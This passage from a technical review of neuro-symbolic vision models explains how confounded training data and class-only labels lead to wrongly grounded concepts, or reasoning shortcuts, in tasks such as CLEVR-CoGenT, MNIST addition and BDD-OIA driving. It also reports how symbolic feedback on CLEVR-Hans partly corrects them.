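| 10% | 81 | 82 |
| 20% | 64 | 68 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 |

At q = 20%, the second rule misses 32% of the scenes it should accept, although the reasoning module has no shortcut of its own. It also wrongly accepts 32% of scenes with two large cubes, because the perception module misreads exactly one cube as the missing cylinder.

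In the last row, the module misreports every cube and cylinder, but the second rule is still always right. With random colours, half the shapes would be wrong and the rule would recognise only 50% of the scenes. A test that reverses the confounder can therefore miss a shortcut that a test with random colours would expose.

For similar reasons, NS-VQA's 63.9% doesn't measure how often it misread shapes. Some questions don't depend on shape, and a system can get others right by luck.

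### The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner

NS-VQA's perception module learned from attribute labels. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, trained a similar system, NS-CL, on images with questions and answers but no attribute labels. NS-CL represents each object *o* as a vector. A small network for each attribute, called an operator, maps that vector into a separate space, where each concept has a vector of its own. The probability that an object is a cube is

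P(cube) = σ((⟨ShapeOf(o), v_cube⟩ − γ) / τ)

Here ⟨·,·⟩ measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, γ and τ are constants, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Separate spaces for shape and colour do not guarantee that the system keeps the two apart, because the shape operator receives the whole object vector, which also encodes colour. When Mao and colleagues trained the concepts directly on condition A, the system learned to classify shape by colour and generalised poorly to condition B.

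A further experiment used pretrained operators and kept them fixed, so only the concept vectors and the question parser learned from condition A. Accuracy was 98.8% on A and 98.9% on B. The operators were presumably trained on images without the colour restriction, because operators trained on condition A would have contained the shortcut. If so, perception trained on uncorrelated images solved the problem, as in the last row for NS-VQA, and the result isn't evidence that NS-CL's structure can separate correlated attributes by itself.

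That structure helped with a different kind of generalisation. Mao and colleagues trained systems on scenes with fewer than six objects and on short questions, then tested them on larger scenes and longer questions. NS-CL's accuracy barely changed (98.9% and 98.8%), while TbD's fell from 98.8% to 91.9%. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), a later overview, still presents this generalisation as one of the approach's strengths. Longer programs only need to reuse concepts that perception already recognises, whereas swapping the palettes makes the concepts themselves unreliable.

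### Correlated attributes without labels

Much of the later research on this problem concerns disentangled representations, in which each attribute of an image has its own number, or code. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to find out what happens when attributes are correlated. With both attributes scaled to run from 0 to 1, they sampled training images with probability

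p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²)

A small σ keeps the two attributes close together. In one dataset of simple 3D scenes, the correlated attributes were an object's size and the viewing angle. The models learned without labels, and a score measured how hard it was to separate two attributes in their codes:

| Correlation | Size and viewing angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
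| medium (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| none | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When size and angle were strongly correlated, one code typically followed their joint increase, and another followed the small deviations from that pattern. The effect was weaker on two other datasets, where the strongest correlation gave scores of 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

Träuble and colleagues also proved that this kind of training favours mixed codes. The models they studied are built on the assumption that their codes vary independently. If one code stood for size and another for angle, the model would give too much probability to combinations that rarely occur in the data. It can match the data exactly only by mixing the two attributes in its codes.

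The mixed codes still contained information about both attributes, and 100 labelled examples were enough to recover much of it. A linear correction fitted to those labels lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels barely improved on this, with scores of 0.15 and 0.10. The linear correction could fail for attributes without a natural order, such as colour, though a small neural network could sometimes do better.

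A second repair needed no attribute labels. Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, without telling the model which one. The models often separated the attributes perfectly, even though the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data.

These repairs may not carry over to CLEVR-CoGenT. Even at σ = 0.2, size and angle vary somewhat independently, so labels can be used to distinguish them. But in CoGenT's condition A, no cube is ever red. A hundred more labelled cubes and cylinders would still be consistent with recognising them by either shape or colour. Image pairs could include a gray cube turning blue, but not one turning red.

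Labelling every attribute doesn't guarantee that a model will separate partially correlated attributes either. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) found that ordinary supervised training failed when attributes were correlated and the data noisy. Training the parts of the representation to be statistically independent also failed. If shape and colour are correlated in the data, correct predictions of them are correlated too, so this training penalizes correct predictions. The paper proposed requiring independence only among examples that share the true value of an attribute, which produced representations that withstood changes in the correlation.

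This weaker requirement can't expose the CoGenT shortcut. A module that goes by colour and one that goes by shape both report "cube" for every cube in condition A, so both satisfy the requirement.

Correlations can also exist within a single labelled value. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) gives the example of activity recognition, where activities correlate with identity because people have habits. A classifier may fail if a user who rarely took brisk walks in the training data starts taking them often. The paper traces the amplified errors mainly to groups that mix several variants within a labelled value.

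*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its method learns by recombining parts of images and doesn't assume that attributes are independent. When one, two or three pairs of attributes were correlated with σ = 0.1, a standard disentanglement score fell only from 0.837 to about 0.80. But this score covers all the attributes together, and Träuble and colleagues found that such scores can miss entanglement in a single pair.

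### Separating objects does not separate attributes

Slots give each object its own vector, but that vector can still mix the object's attributes. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, 2021) tested four slot-based or similar models on scenes in which one object had an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape. The models still separated the objects well, and predictions about the other objects hardly changed, so one unfamiliar object doesn't spoil the other rows of a symbolic table. But the attributes were independent in all five training datasets, so the study can't show what happens when they are correlated.

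Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, came closer to this case. They built scenes from objects with a shape, a size and a material, and reserved a fifth of the 192 combinations for testing. Models trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of all combinations, always with 40,000 images. A network then answered questions using either the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, or slots built from those features. Accuracy on scenes made of unseen combinations was:

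| Representation | Answering network | 80% seen | 40% seen | 20% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features | small | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| slots | small | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| DINOv2 features | larger | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| slots | larger | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots helped a lot when the answering network was small, but made little difference with the larger one. With only 20% of the combinations seen, every version did badly.

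Kapl and colleagues also simulated perfect perception by giving an answering network the true attributes of every object. Its accuracy on unseen combinations was almost 100% after training on 80% of combinations, but it struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%. A learned reasoning module can therefore fail on new combinations even with a correct table of attributes. NS-VQA's fixed Python code had no comparable loss when its table was accurate. This suggests that correct perception helps more when the reasoning steps are fixed in advance, although the two experiments used different scenes.

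### Do large pretrained vision models solve the problem?

A model pretrained on millions of images may have already encountered red cubes and gray cylinders in those images. Mao and colleagues found a small sign that pretraining helps with shape. Without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, NS-CL's accuracy on shape fell from 98.7% to 97.5% on ordinary CLEVR images, while accuracy on the other attributes hardly changed.

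Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied the effect of experience more directly. They first trained networks from scratch to report two attributes of an image, such as a digit and its colour. In one test, each attribute had three values, and the network saw each value with only one value of the other attribute, so the two were completely confounded. Even with four times as many training images of the same kind, accuracy was 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

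Training on more of the combinations did help. Networks that saw fewer than about 10% of them learned spurious features and did no better than chance on unseen combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations reached 60% to 80% when networks saw between 25% and 75% of the combinations, and exceeded 90% on most datasets when they saw more. Condition A of CLEVR-CoGenT contains 16 of the 24 combinations of colour and shape, or two thirds, so NS-VQA failed even though its training data wasn't extremely narrow.

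Uselis and colleagues found that the networks that generalised best had nearly additive features, meaning that the vector for a red cube is roughly the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "cube". They proved that when features are additive, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to classify all the unseen combinations, provided the component vectors are sufficiently independent. In condition A, the spheres would make it possible to distinguish a red cube from a red cylinder. Comparing a gray cube with a gray sphere shows how the vectors for cubes and spheres differ, and comparing a red cylinder with a red sphere does the same for cylinders and spheres. Combining these two differences shows how cubes differ from cylinders.

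Pretrained models have this structure only in part. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape and orientation. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute, but no model generalised perfectly. Pretrained models also did better than networks trained from scratch, and still improved when the final classifier was trained on more combinations. A pretrained model can therefore make the right solution easier to learn, but it can't ensure that a classifier trained on confounded data will learn it. Cunnington and colleagues likewise found that perception got much worse when they fine-tuned the pretrained model BLIP on confounded scenes, though that training set was also smaller.

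The pretraining data also lack many combinations of nouns and adjectives. Uselis and colleagues counted which ones occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, and found that most pairs never appear. Even plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" are rare or absent.

Pretraining can also introduce new confounders. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) showed that vision models pick up traces of the camera and of image compression that people can't normally see. These traces correlate with content. In a large web dataset, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

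To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet so that each class had its own compression setting in a chosen share of its images. As this share grew, networks relied more on compression. Their accuracy rose on test images with the same pairing of class and compression and fell on the original ones. The team also compared training sets of captioned web images with weaker and stronger natural correlations between camera settings and content. Stronger correlations again made the trained models more sensitive to the camera.

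A perception module built on such a model could predict a concept partly from traces the camera left in the image. None of the module's concepts would represent the camera, and separating the object from its background wouldn't remove the traces, because they are in the object's own pixels.

Stojnić and colleagues reduced sensitivity to both compression and camera traces by randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to gray-scale during training. For already trained models, they added a linear layer that made compression settings harder to predict from the features. In both cases, reducing sensitivity to one kind of trace often reduced sensitivity to others.

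Randomly changing colours during training discourages the model from keeping colour information, which is a problem when the table has to record colour. Yi and colleagues avoided this by giving greyscale images only to the shape network, while the rest of the perception module still received colour images.

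## Right answers from wrongly grounded concepts: reasoning shortcuts

NSFR, which avoided the CLEVR-Hans3 shortcuts, used human-supplied rules and a perception module trained on attribute labels. Such labels are expensive, so many neuro-symbolic models are trained without them. People still supply correct rules, but the training images have only class labels, so the perception module must learn from those what a "pedestrian" or a "4" looks like.

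Premise 4 then holds by design, because the model doesn't choose the rules. Premise 2 becomes more likely to fail, because training on class labels rewards any concepts that lead to the right answer under those rules. A model that gets the labels right with wrongly grounded concepts has learned a reasoning shortcut.

### A digit sum with 60 solutions

In MNIST addition, the usual test case, a model sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The rule of addition is given. The perception module gives each image a probability for every value from 0 to 9, and the reasoning module adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of values that produce the sum. For two images with the label 9, this is

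P(9) = Σₐ p₁(a) · p₂(9 − a)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the two images. Training pushes P(9) towards 1. It reaches 1 if the module is certain that the digits are 4 and 5, but also if it is certain that they are 3 and 6, or 0 and 9. Nothing in the formula depends on what the digits really are.

Marconato and colleagues use a training set with only two pairs of digits, each labelled with its sum: a 4 and a 5 labelled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labelled 5. Suppose one network classifies each digit separately and always gives the same digit the same value. It can classify the 4 as anything from 0 to 9, and the label then fixes the value of the 5. It can classify the 3 as anything from 0 to 5, which fixes the 2. So 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the labels, and only one is intended. One of the others classifies 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and more images of the same two pairs would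 not rule it out.

New pairs can shrink the set, but not every new pair does:

| Training pairs | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| also 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 |
| also 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| also 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 |

The pair 5 + 3 links the two original pairs, so the value of the 5 now determines the other three. Adding the pair 4 + 2 rules out no further assignments. The six that remain differ by repeated shifts, each of which raises the values of 5 and 2 by one and lower those of 4 and 3 by one. Every sum stays the same because each pair so far contains one digit whose value rises and one whose value falls. A pair of two 5s breaks this pattern because the shift would raise both values and change their sum.

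If the training data contain every pair of digits, a network that processes one digit at a time has no reasoning shortcuts left, but one that processes both digits at once still has some. For example, it can output "5, 4" for a 4 followed by a 5, and the sum will always be right.

### Pedestrians, red lights and an ambulance

In other tasks, shortcuts remain even when the data are complete and the concepts are simple. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a suite that includes BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images with 16,082 for training. A model must predict which of four actions are safe: driving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. Rules connect these actions to 21 yes-or-no concepts. For instance, a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means the car must stop.

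The problem arises even with two concepts and the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A model that reports a red light whenever a pedestrian is present will still stop whenever it should.

To define this precisely, write *g* for the true concepts in a scene, β(g) for the label that the rules derive from them, and α(g) for the concepts that the model reports. The remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one *g* and

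β(α(g)) = β(g) for every *g* in the training data

The driving example has four possible values of *g*. The model must report an empty road correctly, because no other list of concepts implies "go". It can report each of the other three scenes as a pedestrian, a red light or both, since all three imply "stop". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings fit the labels, and 26 of them are shortcuts, even when the training data includes every combination and has no labelling errors.

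Marconato and colleagues then imagine the same perception module in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light as long as there is no pedestrian in the road. Here is what four of the 27 remappings would lead to in an emergency:

| What the model reports | Pedestrian only | Red light only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true concepts | stop | go | stop |
| "red light" for either or both | go | go | go |
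| "pedestrian" for either or both | stop | stop | stop |
| the two concepts swapped | go | stop | stop |

Under the ordinary rule, the four models behave identically. Under the ambulance rule, a model that reports only red lights makes the vehicle drive at pedestrians, while one that reports only pedestrians leaves it stuck at every red light. Of the 27 remappings, 15 would make the vehicle drive on in at least one scene with a pedestrian, and only 4 give the right action in every scene. The ambulance rule is correct, and the reasoning module applies it correctly.

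Wrong grounding can also do harm when the rules stay the same. If the model stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would be a red light that isn't there. An engineer might prove formally that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true, but the proof does little to ensure safety if the concept stays false when someone is in the road.

### What confounded data add

A reasoning shortcut can arise without a confounder. All 26 shortcuts in the driving example produce the right label for every possible combination of concepts, so a model that had learned one would be equally accurate on confounded and unconfounded splits, giving a confounding gap of zero. Comparing accuracy on the two splits exposed the gray cube confounder in CLEVR-Hans, but it can't detect this kind of error unless the rules change or someone checks the concepts themselves.

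Confounding makes the problem worse, because the labels place no restriction on what a model reports for combinations it never sees. If |E(g)| is the number of concept lists that imply the same label as *g*, and |C| is the number of all possible lists, the number of remappings that fit is

∏ |E(g)| × |C|^m

where the product runs over the combinations in the training data and *m* is the number of missing ones. For pedestrians and red lights, this gives:

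| Combinations in the training data | Remappings that fit | Of these, wrong label for a missing combination |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 27 | 0 |
| never a pedestrian and a red light together | 36 | 9 |
| pedestrians and red lights only together | 48 | 21 |

One of the 21 remappings in the last row detects red lights and ignores pedestrians. It fits the training data because every pedestrian there appears with a red light, but a model that uses it drives on when a pedestrian appears alone. This model has an ordinary shortcut and a confounding gap even though its rules are correct.

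rsbench has a task of this kind with CLEVR-like objects, called CLE4EVR, in which an image is positive if two objects share both colour and shape. When every colour and shape occurs, a model can only mix up which object has which attributes. When some combinations are missing (for example, pink rings never appear with gray spheres), it can also confuse the attributes and report blue cones as red pyramids. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that models for CLEVR and CLEVR-Hans usually learn from attribute labels, which hides whether they would have reasoning shortcuts without them.

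These counts measure how many concept remappings the labels allow, but not how likely training is to find a shortcut, because a real network learns some remappings far more easily than others. For instance, pedestrians and traffic lights look very different, so it may be easier for a network to learn separate concepts for them than to swap them in only some scenes.

### Four causes

According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the functions the perception module can learn.

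The rules determine how many combinations of concepts share a label. With two yes-or-no concepts and the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂, each of the four combinations has a different label, so a model that gets every label right must also have the right concepts. With the rule "c₁ or c₂", three combinations share a label, so a model can mistake one for another and still get the label right.

The training objective matters because class labels alone don't penalise a model for giving two different things the same name. One of the 60 assignments in the digit example reads both 2 and 5 as "4". Also requiring the model to redraw the image from its concepts would rule out this assignment, since "4" would have to stand for two different shapes. However, 36 of the 60 assignments, including the intended one, give the four digits four different values, so even a perfect redrawing requirement would leave 35 shortcuts.

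The number of remappings that fit the labels also depends on what the perception module can learn. Suppose the label is the XOR of two bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A network that reads both bits at once can map each of the four inputs to either of two concept lists that give the right label, so 2⁴ = 16 remappings fit. If the same network has to read each bit separately, only two remain, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

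Counting by hand soon becomes impractical, so Bortolotti and colleagues built a tool, countrss, that expresses the conditions as a logical formula and counts its solutions. They tried it on tasks with three bits, where the label is either the AND of the bits (1 only if all three are 1) or their XOR (1 if an odd number of them are 1). Their counts match a family of 384 remappings in which each reported bit depends on a different true bit. The same counting gives the row for bits that always agree:

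| Training data | Remappings that fit AND | Remappings that fit XOR |
|---|---|---|
| all eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| only 000 and 111 | 42 | 96 |
| one example with the label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| one example with the label 0 | 336 | 192 |

All the counts include the intended remapping. With complete data, the six remappings for AND only reorder the bits, while XOR also allows the model to invert any two of them. When the three bits always agree, an AND model can read just one bit and always output 1 for the other two. The model therefore does not need to detect every concept when the concepts are perfectly correlated.

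Switching to another neuro-symbolic system doesn't remove these remappings. Some systems represent uncertain concepts with probabilities and others with degrees of truth. But when the concepts are certain, they all apply the supplied rules in the same way, so they share every shortcut that maps each scene to one definite list.

### When class labels are enough

If the count shows that only the intended remapping fits, a model that fits the label distribution perfectly must have learned the right concepts, according to a proof that Marconato and colleagues review. The proof assumes unlimited data, images that fully determine their concepts, and rules that give each concept list a single label. It also assumes that a model can't assign all its probability to one label while spreading probability across concept lists that imply different labels.

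Probabilistic logic satisfies this last condition. A model can still split its probability between lists that share a label. If it gives "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of one half each, the rules imply "stop" with certainty. But every such mixture combines definite remappings that fit, so no such mixture is possible if only the intended remapping fits.

Labels rarely determine the concepts so completely. Yang and colleagues, in a result also covered by the review, show that a perception module able to learn any function can have zero error on the labels and unlimited error on the concepts, unless every label in the data corresponds to exactly one concept list. BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four yes-or-no actions, which makes about two million concept lists, some of them impossible, and at most 16 combinations of actions.

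Restricting the perception module makes a guarantee more realistic. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth studied models in which one network reads *k* inputs separately, as in digit addition. They require the rules to give a different label for each concept when all *k* inputs show that same concept. Addition passes, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. XOR fails, because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1. If the rules pass, then

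concept error ≤ constant × (label error)^(1/k)

as the label error approaches zero. For two digits, a label error of 1% therefore limits the concept error only to about 10% times the constant. The guarantee must also depend on which pairs occur in training, since addition passes the test and yet 60 assignments fitted the two pairs in the earlier example. The data need to include examples like the two 5s, which settled the matter there.

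### Checking a task in advance

Researchers can look for reasoning shortcuts before training, because the number of shortcuts depends on the task, not the particular network. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat this search as a constraint problem. A solution assigns a concept to each network output in a way that fits every training example, and the task has no shortcuts if the intended assignment is the only solution. Their main results concern one-to-one assignments, in which each concept belongs to exactly one output.

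A simple check for shortcuts is to swap two concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and see whether the labels still fit. Takemura and colleagues proved that in a task without shortcuts, every such swap must break a constraint, but they also gave a counterexample to the converse. In it, three outputs must take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each value after the first must be one more than the value before it, where 0 follows 2. The intended solution is (0, 1, 2), but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also fit. Swapping any two values in any of these solutions breaks a constraint, so the task passes the check even though it has two shortcuts in which every concept is wrong. A developer who tests only for pairs of confused concepts can therefore miss a longer cycle of confusions.

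Takemura and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A proposed shortcut is easy to verify by checking it against each constraint, but showing that none exists may require searching through a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the size of the task. A method that was fast in every case would imply P = NP. The proof converts any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond one-to-one to the ways of making the formula true, so a fast method for deciding whether the task has a shortcut would also quickly decide whether the formula can be true. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is believed to be harder still.

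These are worst-case results, and real tasks may be easier. Takemura and colleagues searched eight rsbench tasks with a logic solver that stopped after 10,000 solutions. Their results for five of them were:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if outputs may share a concept | Shortcuts if namings are one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| addition with some pairs of the digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
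| addition with only even or only odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Each search took about half a second or less, but the only tasks the solver found to be free of shortcuts had four or five outputs. On BDD-OIA, it could stop once it had found enough shortcuts. The timings therefore don't show how long it would take to certify that a large task has no shortcuts.

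The counts for CLE4EVR and BDD-OIA also come from only two to eight invented examples per task. The full training sets contain many more constraints and may allow far fewer shortcuts. The count is exact for the task with digits from 0 to 4, where the training pairs are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Both shortcuts in that task are shifts like the one in the earlier digit example. Each shift gives two digits the same value, so requiring a one-to-one naming removes both.

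### When the rules are learned as well

If a model learns both its rules and its concepts from class labels alone, errors in one can compensate for errors in the other, so the model can still predict the right labels. Bortolotti and colleagues named this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025).

In one example, the task is to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. A model could map odd digits to 1 and even digits to 0, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which is correct for all the training pairs. For an even-odd pair, it gives −1, which isn't a valid answer. A model with the correct rule could still have wrongly grounded concepts, but in this example it would classify the even-odd pair correctly.

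In the driving example, 27 remappings fit the complete data when the rule is supplied. If the model can also learn any rule over the two concepts, 216 combinations of a remapping and a rule fit. Eight of these are harmless because they differ from the intended solution only in the names of the concepts or in which value means "yes". A person could correct the names afterwards. The other 208 mix up scenes in ways that renaming can't undo.

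A guarantee similar to the earlier one holds if no joint shortcut with definite concepts exists. Under comparable assumptions, a model that fits the labels perfectly has then learned both the concepts and the rule, up to renaming. This condition is much harder to meet. Training on concept labels can make the concepts accurate but still leave the rule wrong, as happened with the set transformer on CLEVR-Hans.

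### Label accuracy and concept accuracy in rsbench

Shortcuts that fit the labels may still be rare in practice, so Bortolotti and colleagues measured how well trained models recover the concepts. They compared five kinds of model:

- DeepProbLog, which applies supplied rules to concept probabilities, as in the formula for digit sums.
- Logic Tensor Networks, which apply supplied rules to degrees of truth.
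- A concept bottleneck model, which learns a simple linear rule and received labels for some of the concepts.
- An ordinary neural network.
- A small network that classifies images from CLIP's features.

The main experiments used three tasks. One is addition with pairs of even digits or pairs of odd digits. Another, Kand-Logic, shows three pictures with three coloured shapes each and asks whether the pictures follow the same pattern, such as "all the colours differ". The last, SDD-OIA, is a computer-rendered version of BDD-OIA with the same 21 concepts. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and give rare classes as much weight as common ones. Each entry shows the score for the labels, then the score for the concepts, averaged over ten training runs:

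| Model | Even/odd addition | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| CLIP features | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

DeepProbLog's result on addition is the clearest case of a reasoning shortcut. The model got nearly all the sums right, but its score for the digits was 0.06, below the roughly 0.1 expected from random guessing, so its errors were systematic. It used only about half of the ten digit values and must therefore have given some different digits the same label.

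A further test, with five training runs, used the XOR of four bits and a separate network for each bit. DeepProbLog classified 99% of the images correctly but only 51% of the bits. Inverting an even number of the four bits never changes the label, so eight solutions fit, and on average they get half of the bits right. If training is equally likely to reach each of the eight, accuracy on the bits should average 50% over many runs, which is close to the observed 51%.

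The other low concept scores are harder to interpret. A reasoning shortcut, strictly defined, fits all the training labels, and several models were far from doing so. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, scored only 0.66 on the sums, so some of their concept errors may reflect poor training. The ordinary network and the CLIP model have no explicit concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues estimated them afterwards with TCAV, a method that looks for a direction in the network's internal values for each concept. They warn that TCAV isn't always reliable.

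The concept bottleneck model was the only one given any concept labels, and unsurprisingly it had the best concept scores on all three tasks. It also had the worst label scores on Kand-Logic and SDD-OIA. Bortolotti and colleagues think its linear rule was too simple for these tasks.

They then tested the SDD-OIA models on 1,000 scenes under an ambulance rule, which allows the vehicle to cross red lights in an emergency:

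| Model | Label score, ordinary rule | Label score, ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Every model got worse, but not necessarily for the same reason. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks can take a new rule without retraining, so with correct concepts they should have lost little. The ordinary network and the CLIP model have no supplied rule to replace, so their losses are weak evidence about grounding. The CLIP model's score of 0.81 suggests that both rules required the same actions in many of the scenes. Even so, DeepProbLog, which can take the correct rule, did worse than the CLIP model on these scenes. Running DeepProbLog's rules on the true concepts of the same 1,000 scenes would show how much of its 18-point loss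 came from wrong grounding.

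## Correcting a shortcut through the symbols

A shortcut does less harm if people can find it and train it away. Symbols should help, because a person can read "gray" in a table and object to it, whereas the features inside a convolutional network have no names. Yi and colleagues, for example, traced NS-VQA's errors to its perception module and repaired that module alone. Stammer and colleagues tried to repair the reasoning module instead on CLEVR-Hans, where the concepts were mostly right but the set transformer used one it should have ignored.

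### How a person corrects the table

Their method was explanatory interactive learning. The model explains a prediction, a person marks what is wrong with the explanation, and training continues with an added penalty when the model's explanation disagrees with that feedback.

Take the earlier scene with a large gray cube, a large red cylinder and a small blue sphere. The set transformer receives the table as a long list of numbers, with one entry for every attribute that each object could have. In the cube's row, "gray" is 1 and the other seven colours are 0. Stammer and colleagues calculate how much each entry contributed to the prediction with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an empty table, raises all the entries together to their real values, and adds up how strongly the class score responds to each one along the way. For entry *j* with value zⱼ, the attribution is

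eⱼ = max(0, zⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂g(αz)/∂zⱼ dα)

Here *g* is the score of the predicted class, and α runs from 0 (the empty table) to 1 (the real table). Entries that count against the class get an attribution of 0.

The person replies with a table of the same shape, in which 1 marks an entry that should matter and 0 marks one that shouldn't. With invented attributions, part of the exchange might look like this:

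| Entry | Attribution | Person's mark | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cube is large | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| cube is gray | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| cube is a cube | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| cylinder is large | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| cylinder is red | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| cylinder is a cylinder | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |

If Aᵢⱼ is the mark for entry *j* of image *i*, the penalty over *N* images is

(λ / N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ)²

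where λ sets its strength. The six differences above add up to 2.94. The network can reduce this total by relying less on gray, but also by relying more on the sizes and shapes.

Often a person knows only that some attribute is irrelevant. In that case Aᵢⱼ = 1 marks a forbidden entry, and the penalty becomes

λ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log pᵢₖ) / ∂zᵢⱼ)²

where pᵢₖ is the probability that the model gives class *k*. The derivative measures how much the output would shift if the entry changed slightly. Unmarked entries cost nothing, so the network can use them freely.

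A single instruction can cover one image, one class or the whole dataset, because "gray" is the same entry in every table. This means nobody has to mark thousands of tables by hand. By contrast, an outline drawn around a cube in one image is no use for the next.

### Results with complete feedback

Stammer and colleagues simulated the person. For the neuro-symbolic model, the simulated feedback marked the attributes in the true class rules. The convolutional network instead received the object outlines from the heat-map test described earlier. Accuracy on the unconfounded split changed as follows:

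| Dataset | Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | convolutional | 70.34 | 70.77 | 1% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | neuro-symbolic | 81.71 | 91.31 | 52% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | convolutional | 84.50 | 89.26 | 31% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | neuro-symbolic | 90.97 | 94.96 | 44% |

Feedback on the symbols removed about half of the errors on CLEVR-Hans3, while feedback on the heat maps removed almost none. The heat-map feedback outlines objects, and an outline cannot separate a cube's colour from its shape. On CLEVR-Hans7, however, the outlines added slightly more points than the symbolic feedback. Several of the extra classes there depend on the position or number of objects, so knowing which objects matter may help.

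The symbolic explanations improved too. For class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3, the total attribution on entries outside the class rule fell from 3.60 to 1.11 per image. On CLEVR-Hans7, they improved least for the two classes that involve counting objects with particular attributes. Stammer and colleagues suspect that the set transformer counts poorly.

The corrected model still had a confounding gap of 8.69 points on CLEVR-Hans3, scoring 100% on the confounded split and 91.31% on the non-confounded one. Perception errors explain part of the gap, since a version given the true symbols was nearly perfect. But such errors should affect both splits about equally, and NSFR, which used the same type of perception module, scored almost the same on both. The corrected model may therefore still fall back on gray when perception gets another entry wrong.

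A larger concern is that the simulated person already knew the class rules. Anyone who can state those rules can write them directly into the reasoning module, as NSFR's designers did, with better results on CLEVR-Hans3. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can learn from perfect feedback. The case for symbols also depends on real people noticing the shortcut in the explanations, which the experiment does not test.

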